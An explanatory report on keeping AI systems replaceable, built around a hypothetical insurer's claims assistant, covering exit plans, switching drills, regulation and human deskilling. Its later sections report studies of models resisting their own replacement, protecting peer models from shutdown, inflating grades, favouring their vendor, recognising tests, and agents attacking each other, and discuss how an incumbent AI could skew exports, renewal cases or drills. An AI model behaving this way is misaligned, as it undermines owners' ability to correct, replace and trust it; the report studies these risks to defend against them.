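The insurer's board could allow for both problems when it writes the clause. It could require a comparison of the assistant and the fallback on the same claims nine months before expiry, and treat inconclusive results as a reason to start switching to the fallback. It could also limit itself to one extension without new evidence, much as Utah limits its pilots. If the board missed the date, a quarter of the claims could pass to the fallback each month until it voted. The insurer could carry out this penalty provided the fallback can handle 2,500 claims in the first month.

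## What does a switching drill test?

A switching drill tests whether an exit plan is accurate. An exit plan is a written plan for leaving a supplier, and it lists the expected steps, times and costs, and the alternative to be used.

Rereading a plan rarely reveals its worst faults. On 1 October 2020, a memory fault in a storage device stopped trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for the whole day. A second device was supposed to take over automatically, but a wrong setting prevented it. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found that the platform ran in two data centres but the bank's supplier had tested its performance in only one.

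Exit plans for AI also go out of date quickly. The vendor may have changed the fallback model since anyone last tried it, and the claims handlers who remember doing the work without AI may have left.

### Four grades of drill

| Grade | What the insurer does | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Staff talk through a scenario hour by hour | Unclear authority, missing contacts, steps that take longer than the contract allows | Anything that nobody in the room knows |
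| Parallel run | The fallback works on copies of real claims while the incumbent makes the decisions that count | Error rate, cost per claim, badly formatted output | Faults in sending payments and letters, and strain on staff |
| Partial live switch | The fallback decides a share of real claims | Broken connections, slow approvals, complaints from customers | Capacity at full load, and anything the fallback still borrows from the incumbent |
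| Full switch | The incumbent receives no claims for a fixed period | All of the above | Problems that take longer than the period to appear |

Verint's comparison of candidate models resembled a parallel run, although it used stored questions instead of the day's incoming work. A parallel run is the safest way to measure quality, and the insurer could score the results with its own test suite. But it can't test the payment connection, because engineers have to block the fallback's access to the payment system to keep it from paying claims the incumbent has already paid.

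In a partial live switch, the insurer should pick claims at random and exclude only those where a delay could do serious harm. If managers send the fallback only simple claims, it will look better than it is. In a full switch, the length of the drill matters more, because staff can cover for a shortage of people for a day by working late, but after two weeks the shortage shows up as a backlog.

### What financial regulators require

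The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. Article 28, in the copy on Hannes Snellman's site, requires financial firms to be able to leave contracts for technology services that support a critical or important function without disrupting their business or lowering the quality of service to clients. Exit plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically", in proportion to the firm's size and risks. If the hypothetical insurer operates in the EU, the rule would almost certainly cover its claims assistant, because a long interruption would seriously disrupt service to policyholders.

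DORA doesn't define "sufficiently". The European Central Bank's guide to cloud outsourcing (ECB, 2025) is more detailed, and covers the large banks that the ECB supervises. It recommends, at a minimum, an in-depth desktop review by people who know cloud technology. It also recommends that banks walk through the tasks with the staff who would perform them, periodically test the most critical steps of the migration, and have someone who didn't write the plan check that it is feasible. The guide isn't binding, and it doesn't recommend a full live exit. It mostly recommends careful discussion, with live tests of selected steps.

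DORA does require a yearly test in which a firm switches from its main computer systems to its spare capacity. This requirement is stricter, but a bank could meet it by moving from one of its cloud provider's data centres to another, which would teach it nothing about leaving the provider. The ECB guide treats losing the provider as a separate danger, since a provider can technically cut off any customer at any time. It recommends planning for an extreme case in which some or all cloud services are unavailable.

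The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. Its *Outsourcing and third party risk management* distinguishes a planned exit, for commercial reasons for example, from a "stressed exit" after a supplier fails or becomes insolvent. The PRA expects firms to test their plans for stressed exits "as far as possible". Firms should define success beforehand in measurable terms, such as cost, time and functionality, and manage any risks the test creates. The PRA doesn't say which grade of drill is enough. A firm could argue that a full switch isn't possible, and for a bank's core systems that might be true.

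In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for losing a company that administered their policies. Its findings are especially relevant to a fallback that depends on people. Good plans covered how many extra staff the insurer would need to take the work back, where they would sit, and whether the supplier's employees could transfer to the insurer. The best also had evidence that someone had tested the main assumptions.

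#### What supervisors have found

The published findings suggest that many firms have a plan but haven't tested it. Thomas Murray's *What's Next for DORA in 2026?* (2026), a set of slides from a risk consultancy, lists "outdated or untested recovery plans" among the findings of BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. According to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), early inspections led by the ECB repeatedly found exit strategies that were untested or too generic, with wording such as "migrate to a comparable provider". Both companies sell help with compliance and report the supervisors' findings second-hand, but the ECB has said something similar itself. After its first cyber stress test, in 2024, it concluded that banks had "room for improvement", starting with how they would keep operating after an attack, according to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room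 for improvement' for banks* (2024).

The software company Fabasoft reports that many technology contracts at German financial firms have no exit plan, and that a plan is less likely where the service is easier to replace. Firms may be sensibly concentrating on the services that are harder to replace, but without a test they can't be sure that the others are easy to replace.

Banks themselves consider most of their critical outsourced services hard to replace. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions that large banks outsource are difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% are also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. These banks therefore have no easy exit from nearly four-fifths of their critical outsourcing, and supervisors can hardly demand a full switch where a bank has no alternative.

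DORA also requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. According to the consultancy Projective Group, the register records whether an up-to-date exit plan exists and whether the firm could bring the service in-house. A firm can truthfully answer yes to both without having tried out the plan or brought the service in-house.

### Organisations that switch for real

#### Netflix and Google

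Netflix runs on Amazon's cloud in several regions of the world, and regularly moves all of its customers' traffic out of one region as an exercise. When part of Amazon's Virginia region failed in September 2015, Netflix's service dipped only briefly, and the company credited the exercises. Practice also helped its engineers see which steps were slow, and by 2018 they had cut the time needed to move traffic out of a region from about 45 minutes to less than ten.

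Google has run company-wide disaster exercises since 2006. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes a different kind of drill, for an internal service called Chubby that many other Google systems rely on. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began to build software that couldn't work without it. Google therefore set a reliability target for Chubby and tries not to exceed it by much. If Chubby hasn't had a real failure in a quarter, engineers deliberately shut it down briefly, and any team that depends on it too heavily soon finds out. People and programs could come to depend on an AI system in the same way if it works well every day.

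The same book describes a drill that went wrong. Engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred to see what depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company couldn't use important systems. The engineers stopped the test, but their method for undoing the change failed, and they needed about an hour to restore access. The drill revealed a hidden dependency and taught them to test the undo method before starting.

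These companies have an advantage the insurer lacks. Netflix runs the same software in every region, so a successful switch gives customers the same service as before. The insurer would be switching to a different model, or to people, so it would have to measure the quality of the decisions as well as the speed of the move.

#### Stock exchanges

In February 2021, a fault stopped trading on the National Stock Exchange of India for about four hours, but the exchange didn't move to its backup site. India's market regulator then gave exchanges 30 minutes to declare a disaster after a serious fault, and another 45 to start running from the backup site. On Saturday 2 March 2024, the exchange moved to its backup site partway through a special session of real trading. A short weekend session is an easier test than a busy weekday, but it rehearses the decision to move, which the exchange didn't make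 in 2021.

Backup systems bring their own risks. In January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions for many shares. Prices swung sharply, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades. It traced the problem to a manual error involving its disaster recovery configuration.

#### Hospitals

Hospitals must be able to treat patients when their electronic records go down, and US government safety guides recommend practising this at least once a year. Evidence from real outages suggests that many staff aren't ready. In 2018 Ethan Larsen and colleagues studied 76 reports of safety problems during outages. In 46% of them, either the hospital had no procedure for working without the system or staff didn't follow it. People file these reports when something goes wrong, so they can't show how often hospitals cope well.

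The length of a drill also matters. A cyberattack in October 2020 left the University of Vermont Medical Center without electronic records for about four weeks, and some of its younger clinicians had hardly ever used paper charts. An afternoon drill would not have prepared them to work on paper for that long.

### Can people take the work back?

People might forget how to handle claims if an AI system does it for them, whereas a second vendor's model keeps that ability while on standby. The best evidence comes from medicine, where some clinics have switched off an AI system and measured how well doctors worked without it.

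#### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It was active only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

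Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

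This doesn't prove that the software caused the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits.

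Another of the study's figures supports the sceptics. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But the rates with and without the software would both have fallen if something else had made all examinations less thorough that winter. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same at about 0.06 per examination.

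#### Later evidence

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. A larger trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. This is close to a full switching drill, because the doctors lost the software completely and the researchers measured how they performed without it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's before-and-after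 difference was statistically significant.

Three differences between the studies may explain their conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones that the Polish doctors missed. Finally, the software hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. If the effect is real but temporary, handlers would perform worst in the first few days of a drill.

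If AI caused the fall at the Polish clinics, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. The clinics still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the software arrived, more than the fifth of tasks that *The enrichment paradox* recommended doing unaided.

Practice may still bring back a skill that has faded. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested beginners who had learned to stitch under a microscope a year earlier. They had slowed down, but a single repeat attempt made them about six minutes faster, returning them to roughly their old speed. The quality of their stitching also improved but stayed below its earlier level. The study did not involve AI, and judging a claim is very different from stitching, but the results suggest that a drill should measure errors separately from speed, because speed may recover first.

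How people use AI also seems to matter. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people told to adopt an AI's output reasoned worse 20 minutes later, without the AI, than people who had never used it. People who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did not reason worse. The insurer could easily copy this by asking handlers to record their own decision on some claims before they see the assistant's.

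New staff present a harder problem. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill someone had, from "never-skilling", the failure to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. A short drill can refresh an experienced handler's memory, but it can't give a recruit years of experience with difficult claims. But some AI systems help people learn. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons who practised stitching with an AI system that showed them an expert's movements still did better than other trainees when it was off. Unlike that system, which taught trainees to do the task themselves, the insurer's assistant does the task for handlers.

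### A drill for the insurer's claims assistant

Suppose the insurer has a second vendor's model on standby and 12 claims handlers. All the figures for this drill are invented.

**Scope.** For 12 days, the drill covers a random quarter of new claims, or 1,000 claims. The standby model processes 800 of them, and three handlers process the other 200 without AI. Urgent claims, such as those from families who can't live in their homes, are excluded.

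**Trigger.** The drill simulates the current vendor closing the insurer's account without notice. Staff know the month of the drill but not the day. At 9am on a Tuesday, the head of operations cuts off the assistant's access to the chosen claims.

The team stops the drill and returns the claims to the assistant if more than 150 are waiting, if anyone pays the wrong person, or if checkers find more than ten wrong decisions in the first 50 they examine. The team has tested this return before the drill.

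| Measure | Exit plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the standby model handles its full share | 4 hours | 30 hours |
| Largest backlog | 11 claims | 83 claims |
| Time to clear the backlog | 8 hours | 60 hours |
| Wrong decisions by the standby model | 5%, the same as the assistant | 7% (21 of 300 checked) |
| Wrong decisions by handlers | 5% | 8% (16 of 200 checked) |
| Handlers' time per claim | 20 minutes | 50 minutes at first, 35 by the end |

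The standby model caused none of the 30-hour delay. Staff spent two hours finding someone with the authority to approve the switch and another eight getting the second vendor to raise its request limit. The fraud-checking tool caused the remaining 20 hours of delay because it rejected every request without the first vendor's credentials. The standby model's share was about 67 claims a day, so 83 piled up during the delay. It could process 100 a day, enough to handle new claims and clear about 33 old ones. If the insurer had switched every claim at once, about 417 would have been waiting.

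The error rates are uncertain. With 300 claims checked, the standby model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 10%, so it might be no worse than the assistant. If the rate is 7%, using the standby model for everything would add 200 wrong decisions a month. The handlers made 11 mistakes in their first 100 claims and five in their next 100, which may be because they were regaining the skill or may be luck.

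The handlers' speed matters most for the board. At 35 minutes a claim and 130 working hours a month, 12 handlers could process about 2,700 claims a month if they dropped everything else. That would just cover the quarter of claims the board might pass to the fallback if it missed a renewal date. At their starting speed of 50 minutes, they could process only about 1,900. If the insurer lost both models, the backlog would grow by about 7,300 claims a month even at the faster speed. The handlers are therefore a fallback for urgent or disputed claims, and the insurer would need to hire many more people before it could do without AI.

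The team also found two hidden dependencies after the drill. The approved wording for refusal letters existed only in the assistant's prompts, so the handlers had been copying old letters. The bills also showed that the standby model had been searching past decisions with an embedding model from the first vendor. The search worked during the drill because the first vendor's account was still open for the other three-quarters of claims. In a real exit, it would have failed on the first morning.

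The repair list gives each job an owner and a test that shows it is finished:

- **Authority:** name two people who can order a switch, and telephone them without warning at a weekend.
- **Capacity:** put a higher request limit in the second vendor's contract, then send a full day's volume of test claims.
- **Fraud check:** give the tool credentials that belong to the insurer, and run 50 claims through it from each model.
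- **Search:** re-encode past decisions with an embedding model that doesn't depend on the first vendor, and repeat the search tests with that vendor blocked.
- **Letters:** move the approved wording into a shared library that handlers can use without the assistant.
- **Handlers' practice:** give every handler some claims to decide unaided each month, and track their errors and speed.

Even a good result would have somewhat overstated readiness, because staff knew the month of the drill. Managers could avoid booking holidays then, and engineers could check the standby model beforehand. A first drill probably should be announced, to limit the harm if something goes badly wrong, but later ones can come with less warning. The next drill should also be a full switch for two days with every connection to the first vendor blocked, because a partial drill can't show where the fallback still depends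 on that vendor.

Real claimants bear some of the risk. Checkers looked at only 300 of the standby model's 800 decisions. At an error rate of 7%, about 35 of the other 500 would be wrong, ten more than if the assistant had decided them. The insurer should check the 500 too, starting with the refusals, and correct any mistakes before it considers the drill finished.

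## Would these measures hold against a misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developer or owner didn't intend. Portability, second vendors, expiry dates and drills mostly address the expense of leaving a supplier, not misalignment. They could still work against an AI system that merely favours its own vendor or its own renewal, if the organisation keeps it away from a few key tasks. They would protect much less against a system that was more capable than the people checking it and deliberately hid what it was doing.

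### The argument that an AI system could entrench itself

Entrenchment is the process by which a system becomes too costly or disruptive to remove, whether or not anyone intends it. The argument that a misaligned AI could entrench itself has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system influences how people organise work around it.
2. It has some tendency to favour its own continuation.
3. The organisation's dependence on it grows faster than anyone checks.
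4. So removal eventually becomes too costly to choose, even when the owner would be better off without the system.

#### Do models steer work towards their own vendor?

Premise 1 has good evidence in at least one area, computer code. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks in which a program needs an outside service, such as file storage or translation, and several companies sell a comparable one. They tested ten models whose makers sell such services or have close ties to a company that does. Three models without such ties served as a baseline, because any model may pick a popular service:

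provider bias = share of a model's code that uses its own provider − share of the baseline models' code that uses that provider

In one messaging task, for example, Amazon's models wrote code for Amazon's service, while every other model wrote code for Google's. The table shows the largest biases, in percentage points, and one model whose bias changed direction.

| Model | Provider | Single pieces of code | Agent building a ten-file project |
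|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Below zero | +16.3 |

Catal and colleagues found that six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias towards their own provider when they wrote single pieces of code. All seven models that were also tested as agents favoured their own provider in that role. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the bias. It cut Nova Pro's bias as an agent from 51.0 points to 10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

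Early choices also tended to stick. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file of a project, Google's share of the later, unrelated files was 90.3%. Part of this reflects the model's general preference for Google, which it chose first in about three-quarters of its projects. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is stronger evidence because it started with Alibaba in only 4.5% of projects. In those projects, Alibaba's share of the later files was 77.8%, although there were only about nine of them.

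Catal and colleagues warn against treating any of this as evidence of intent. A company that trains a model on its own manuals and code could produce the bias by accident. The bias also favours a company rather than the survival of a particular model. But it still raises the customer's switching costs. If the hypothetical insurer had its vendor's coding agent build the connections for its claims assistant, the insurer could end up with more of that vendor's services than anyone had decided to buy. One of the 20 tasks was to choose an embedding model, which is the kind of hidden dependency the insurer found after its drill.

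#### Do models favour their own continuation?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models have sometimes acted against their own removal in laboratory tests. It is unclear how far such results apply to ordinary use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies and abilities in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm. The main weakness of the evidence was that it came from artificial settings. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it can't settle the question for current ones.

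When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it slightly less confident about its models.

A milder tendency is easier to measure. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 invented upgrade decisions, each twice. The model played the system in use the first time and the proposed replacement the second, with the same test scores both times. The replacement's average score was always higher, by up to five percentage points.

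A model that weighed only the evidence would give the same advice whether it was the system in use or the proposed replacement. Thirteen of the 23 models contradicted themselves in more than 40% of cases, opposing the switch as the system in use and supporting it as the replacement. As the system in use, they often cited switching costs and operational risks that nobody had mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. Contradiction rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4.

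This may be role-playing rather than self-preservation. A model told that it is the system in use may argue for keeping that system, as a lawyer would argue for a client. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure doesn't reveal motives. The difference hardly matters to a board that relies on the advice.

The tendency may also change between model generations. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer models express much less aversion to retirement than older ones, but doesn't treat the change as entirely good news. Starlight wrote the essay on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group that objects to how AI companies retire models. The attitude a model expresses toward retirement may also be a poor guide to what it would do.

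#### Does dependence outrun the checks?

The evidence for premise 3 is indirect. In Kim's GitHub data, AI assistants helped with many commits, but few commit messages mentioned a test. Financial supervisors reportedly keep finding exit plans that nobody has tried. A proper test of the premise would track an organisation's switching costs for several years and compare them with its efforts to check those costs. Without such a study, the claim that switching costs grow faster than those efforts is a guess.

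The Pentagon's exit from Claude counts against the conclusion, because the department completed it within months even though some staff resisted.

#### Would ordinary incentives do the same?

Sceptics can reply that the same dependence arises without premise 2. Cable companies won nearly all of their franchise renewals, although cable networks have no tendencies of their own. Vendors profit from lock-in, staff prefer the tools they know, and managers put off expensive work. Premises 1 and 3 may therefore be enough for the conclusion.

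The sceptics are right about how most dependence arises, so a firm that can't get rid of an AI system has learned almost nothing about whether the system is misaligned. Premise 2 also matters because it affects whether the owner can trust the remedies. Unlike the city's cable network, the insurer's assistant is linked to the document and email systems, so it could read the file on its own renewal and draft the report on its own performance.

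Uuk and colleagues use a related distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI because of competition or trust until oversight becomes impractical, much as in the gradual disempowerment argument. In active loss of control, the AI system evades oversight. Replaceability would help with both, but the system would interfere with the measures meant to keep it replaceable only in the active case.

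### What each measure assumes about the incumbent

#### Portability

Portability depends on the incumbent system not deciding what goes into the export. The usual way of moving between consumer assistants doesn't meet this condition. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells new users to ask their old assistant to list everything it has stored about them and then to confirm that the list is complete, so the old assistant both writes the export and checks it. Even a well-behaved model could leave things out by mistake. Claude's settings page shows users their stored memories directly, which is safer because the model doesn't have to repeat them.

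The insurer can copy memory records and original letters straight from storage. If it had to rely on an export that the assistant wrote, it could first plant 60 invented facts in test accounts and check that the export included them all. An export that dropped 5% of entries at random would miss at least one of the 60 about 95% of the time. The test wouldn't reliably catch selective omissions, such as leaving out only records of the assistant's mistakes.

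#### A second vendor

A second vendor's model can safely judge the incumbent only if it doesn't share the incumbent's tendencies, and it may share them. All eight models named in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, from six developers, acted to protect other models from being shut down without being asked. Fortune (2026) reports that models acting as graders raised the scores of weak models to keep them above the threshold for shutdown. In another Fortune report, the researchers suggested that the cause may be a general aversion to harming other agents. That aversion would distort a drill's results as much as self-preservation would.

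Models can also be biased in favour of a switch. Many of the models that Migliarini and colleagues tested argued for their own installation when they were the proposed replacement, so a rival vendor's model might favour a switch too readily. Models also favoured their own vendor's products. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to decide on its own replacement, it accepted Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower test scores.

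The insurer can still use a second model as a substitute, but neither vendor's model should decide which of the two is better.

#### An expiry date

An expiry date is a reliable check only if the AI system up for renewal doesn't write the case for keeping it. A busy manager could let it do so without noticing, by asking it to draft the performance report for the board.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) suggests what a misaligned AI might write if it drafted the case for its own renewal. Researchers deliberately trained models to treat their continued operation as worth preserving, and the models learned to argue from accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. Some training examples left out any personal stake but still recommended continuing because stopping would cause operational losses. A board couldn't tell such a recommendation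 from an ordinary renewal case, and the losses might well be real.

Such arguments matter most when the incumbent and the alternative are nearly equal, which is also when Migliarini and colleagues found the most contradictions. Telling models to accept replacement reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them. One Qwen model contradicted itself in 76.6% of cases without the instruction and 32.1% with it.

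The insurer could adapt the study's method as a simple check. It would give a model the same figures twice, once telling the model that it is the system in use and once that it is the replacement. If the advice changed, the insurer would ignore it. Consistent advice could still be wrong, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was willing to accept weaker replacements. Switching costs measured in a drill are a better basis for the decision.

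#### A switching drill

A drill assumes that the incumbent behaves as it would in a real removal. This assumption matters when the incumbent helps with the handover, for example by summarising open claims. Often it doesn't affect the result, because the drill measures the fallback and the incumbent takes no part in the work.

Models can often distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it detects that its actions have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. A simple classifier could separate the two with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a moderate signal, and it doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

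Migliarini and colleagues found tentative evidence that some models behave differently when they know they are being tested. When the words "This is an evaluation" were added, one reasoning model's rate of contradiction fell from 33% to 20%. But that model's rate varied by about 15 points from run to run, so the fall could be chance. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes, so its silence doesn't show that it is unaware of the test.

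A model is less likely to recognise a drill as a test if the drill is realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares how often GPT-5.2 identified conventional evaluations, simulated deployments and real use as tests. On all three measures, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The rates in the relevant conventional evaluations were much further from those in real use. A partial live switch should be more realistic still, because the claims and the cut-off are real.

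Cutting off the assistant might not stop everything it had started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about agents in testing, notes that an agent may have passed work to another agent, scheduled a later action or launched a program that keeps running. It recommends keeping records and shutdown controls where agents can't alter them. During a drill, the insurer should therefore check for activity under the assistant's credentials after the cut-off.

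### Keeping the incumbent out of its own replacement

One rule deals with most of these assumptions: the incumbent shouldn't control anything that affects whether it stays. The insurer could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | What the assistant must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test claims | A senior handler, in storage outside the vendor's systems | Read or change them |
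| Export the data | An engineer, directly from storage | Choose what to include |
| Run the migration | Engineers, with tools from an unrelated supplier | Approve steps or hold the passwords |
| Judge the results | Handlers who don't know which system made each decision | Mark its own work |
| Choose the drill dates | The internal auditor | See the schedule |
| Write the renewal case | Someone outside the claims department | Draft or edit it |

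An AI system counts as unrelated here if a different company developed its model and it has no access to the incumbent's memory or messages. People should still make the final judgement, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

A migration also needs one clear set of instructions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told three groups of Claude agents to convert the same system into different programming languages. The groups began to attack one another because their instructions were incompatible, and they needed no survival motive to do so. The insurer could create a similar conflict if it told a new agent to take over the claims service while the old agent still had orders to keep it running. The insurer should withdraw the old agent's instructions and access as soon as the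 fallback is ready.

#### Drill dates that nobody can predict

The assistant can read email and documents, so it may see any drill date that staff discuss in writing. After a first, announced drill, the auditor could draw lots every Monday, with a 1-in-13 chance of a short drill that week. That would average four drills a year, and the assistant couldn't use the time since the last drill to predict the next one.

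The drawback is a one-in-eight chance that a given six months will pass without a drill. The insurer could set a maximum gap, but drills close to that limit would be easier to predict. A drill should also begin exactly like a real removal, with the same order from the same people. The board could wait until after the drill to decide whether to bring the assistant back.

#### A fallback without AI

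At least one fallback should work without AI, so that it is still available if the insurer no longer trusts any vendor's models. The insurer's handlers could cover only the urgent and disputed claims, but even that would make it easier for the board to refuse a renewal if it doubted both the incumbent and the standby model.

### Can people stay in charge once AI does most of the technical work?

These safeguards need people with the time and skill to carry them out. If agents write the connectors, repair the tests and plan the migration, the engineer who approves the changes may barely understand them. Anthropic raised this problem in its study of the conflicting agents, writing that current institutions rest on "assumptions about the sufficiency of oversight at human speed" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*).

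People probably can't go on doing whole migrations by hand, but separation doesn't require them to. *SiliconBench* (2026), a benchmark of software for running language models on desktop computers, divides the work in a way the insurer could copy. A Claude Code agent updates the software, runs the benchmark and proposes fixes. It is allowed to change only the settings for each model and the code that connects each program to the benchmark. People control the test workloads and the scoring, and they review the agent's changes before rerunning the benchmark for the official results.

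The agent was still useful within those limits. It once found why about 92% of a program's answers on one task were unreadable. However, the published examples come from only five early runs, and a benchmark is much simpler than the work of a claims department.

The insurer could likewise let agents write and repair most of the code while its handlers kept control of the test claims and the scoring. Checking 300 claims at 35 minutes each would take 175 hours, about a ninth of the handlers' monthly working hours, which is manageable a few times a year.

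Permissions are a weaker safeguard if the system is good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any models it had released by then. The insurer should therefore keep its test claims and drill schedule on systems not connected to the assistant, rather than rely on a setting that forbids access.

The objection is hardest to answer where people can no longer tell a good decision from a bad one. Handlers who have never decided claims unaided can't write a reliable set of test claims, and in some technical fields there may soon be nobody who can check the work. The insurer would then have to let one AI system judge another, even though their errors are correlated and they may share tendencies. It should therefore separate these tasks while it still employs handlers who can judge a claim themselves.

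## What does replaceability cost, and does it survive competition?

Every safeguard against entrenchment costs money, even in years when nobody has to remove an AI system. A firm under pressure from rivals may drop the safeguards to save that money.

### What the hypothetical insurer would pay for

Suppose the insurer keeps a tested model from a second vendor on standby. All the amounts are invented.

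| Cost | A year |
|---|---|
| Test claims on the standby model | $60,000 |
| Engineers' time on a second set of prompts and connections | $50,000 |
| Discount the insurer gives up by refusing a three-year commitment | $40,000 |
| Vendor-specific features it leaves unused or adopts late | $20,000 |
| Switching drills | $20,000 |
| Security reviews of the extra software and vendor | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$200,000** |

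That is a tenth of what the assistant costs, or $1.67 a claim.

Integrating a second model takes a lot of work because developers have to repeat part of what they did to install the first. In Kim's data, developers who added an abstraction layer while replacing a model changed a median of 164 lines of code, compared with 6 in applications that only sent prompts. Practice reduces the work. At Tursio, the first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues report that their structured method cut this to a couple of weeks.

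The insurer could rent a gateway instead of running its own. OpenRouter, the largest, adds 5.5% to the price of its credits, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, putting the insurer's whole $2 million bill through OpenRouter would add $110,000 a year, more than half of the budget for replaceability.

The cost of vendor-specific features is harder to estimate. With prompt caching, for example, a vendor stores the unchanging part of a long prompt and charges much less to read it again. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that caching also helps vendors keep customers, and that hosted memory and search indexes can make leaving more expensive even while the price of using the models falls. Messer compares such features to PL/SQL, a programming language that worked only on Oracle's databases. Companies wrote decades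 of business rules in it and had to rewrite them all if they wanted to leave. Avoiding these features makes it easier for the insurer to switch vendors, but it pays more or waits longer for something its rivals already use.

Extra software also gives attackers more targets. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, the open-source gateway. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes and traces the attack to a security-scanning tool the project used. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that the altered versions may have exposed passwords and keys from more than 2,500 organisations. Customers who ran the official packaged version were unaffected because it uses fixed versions of its components.

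A gateway often holds the keys to every vendor's service, so a single theft could force the insurer to cut off its main model and its standby on the same day. A dishonest gateway could also change the instructions a model sends to other software. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites research that found malicious routers already changing such instructions or stealing secrets. If the insurer's assistant can send payments, adding a gateway for resilience introduces a serious risk.

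### When preparation pays for itself

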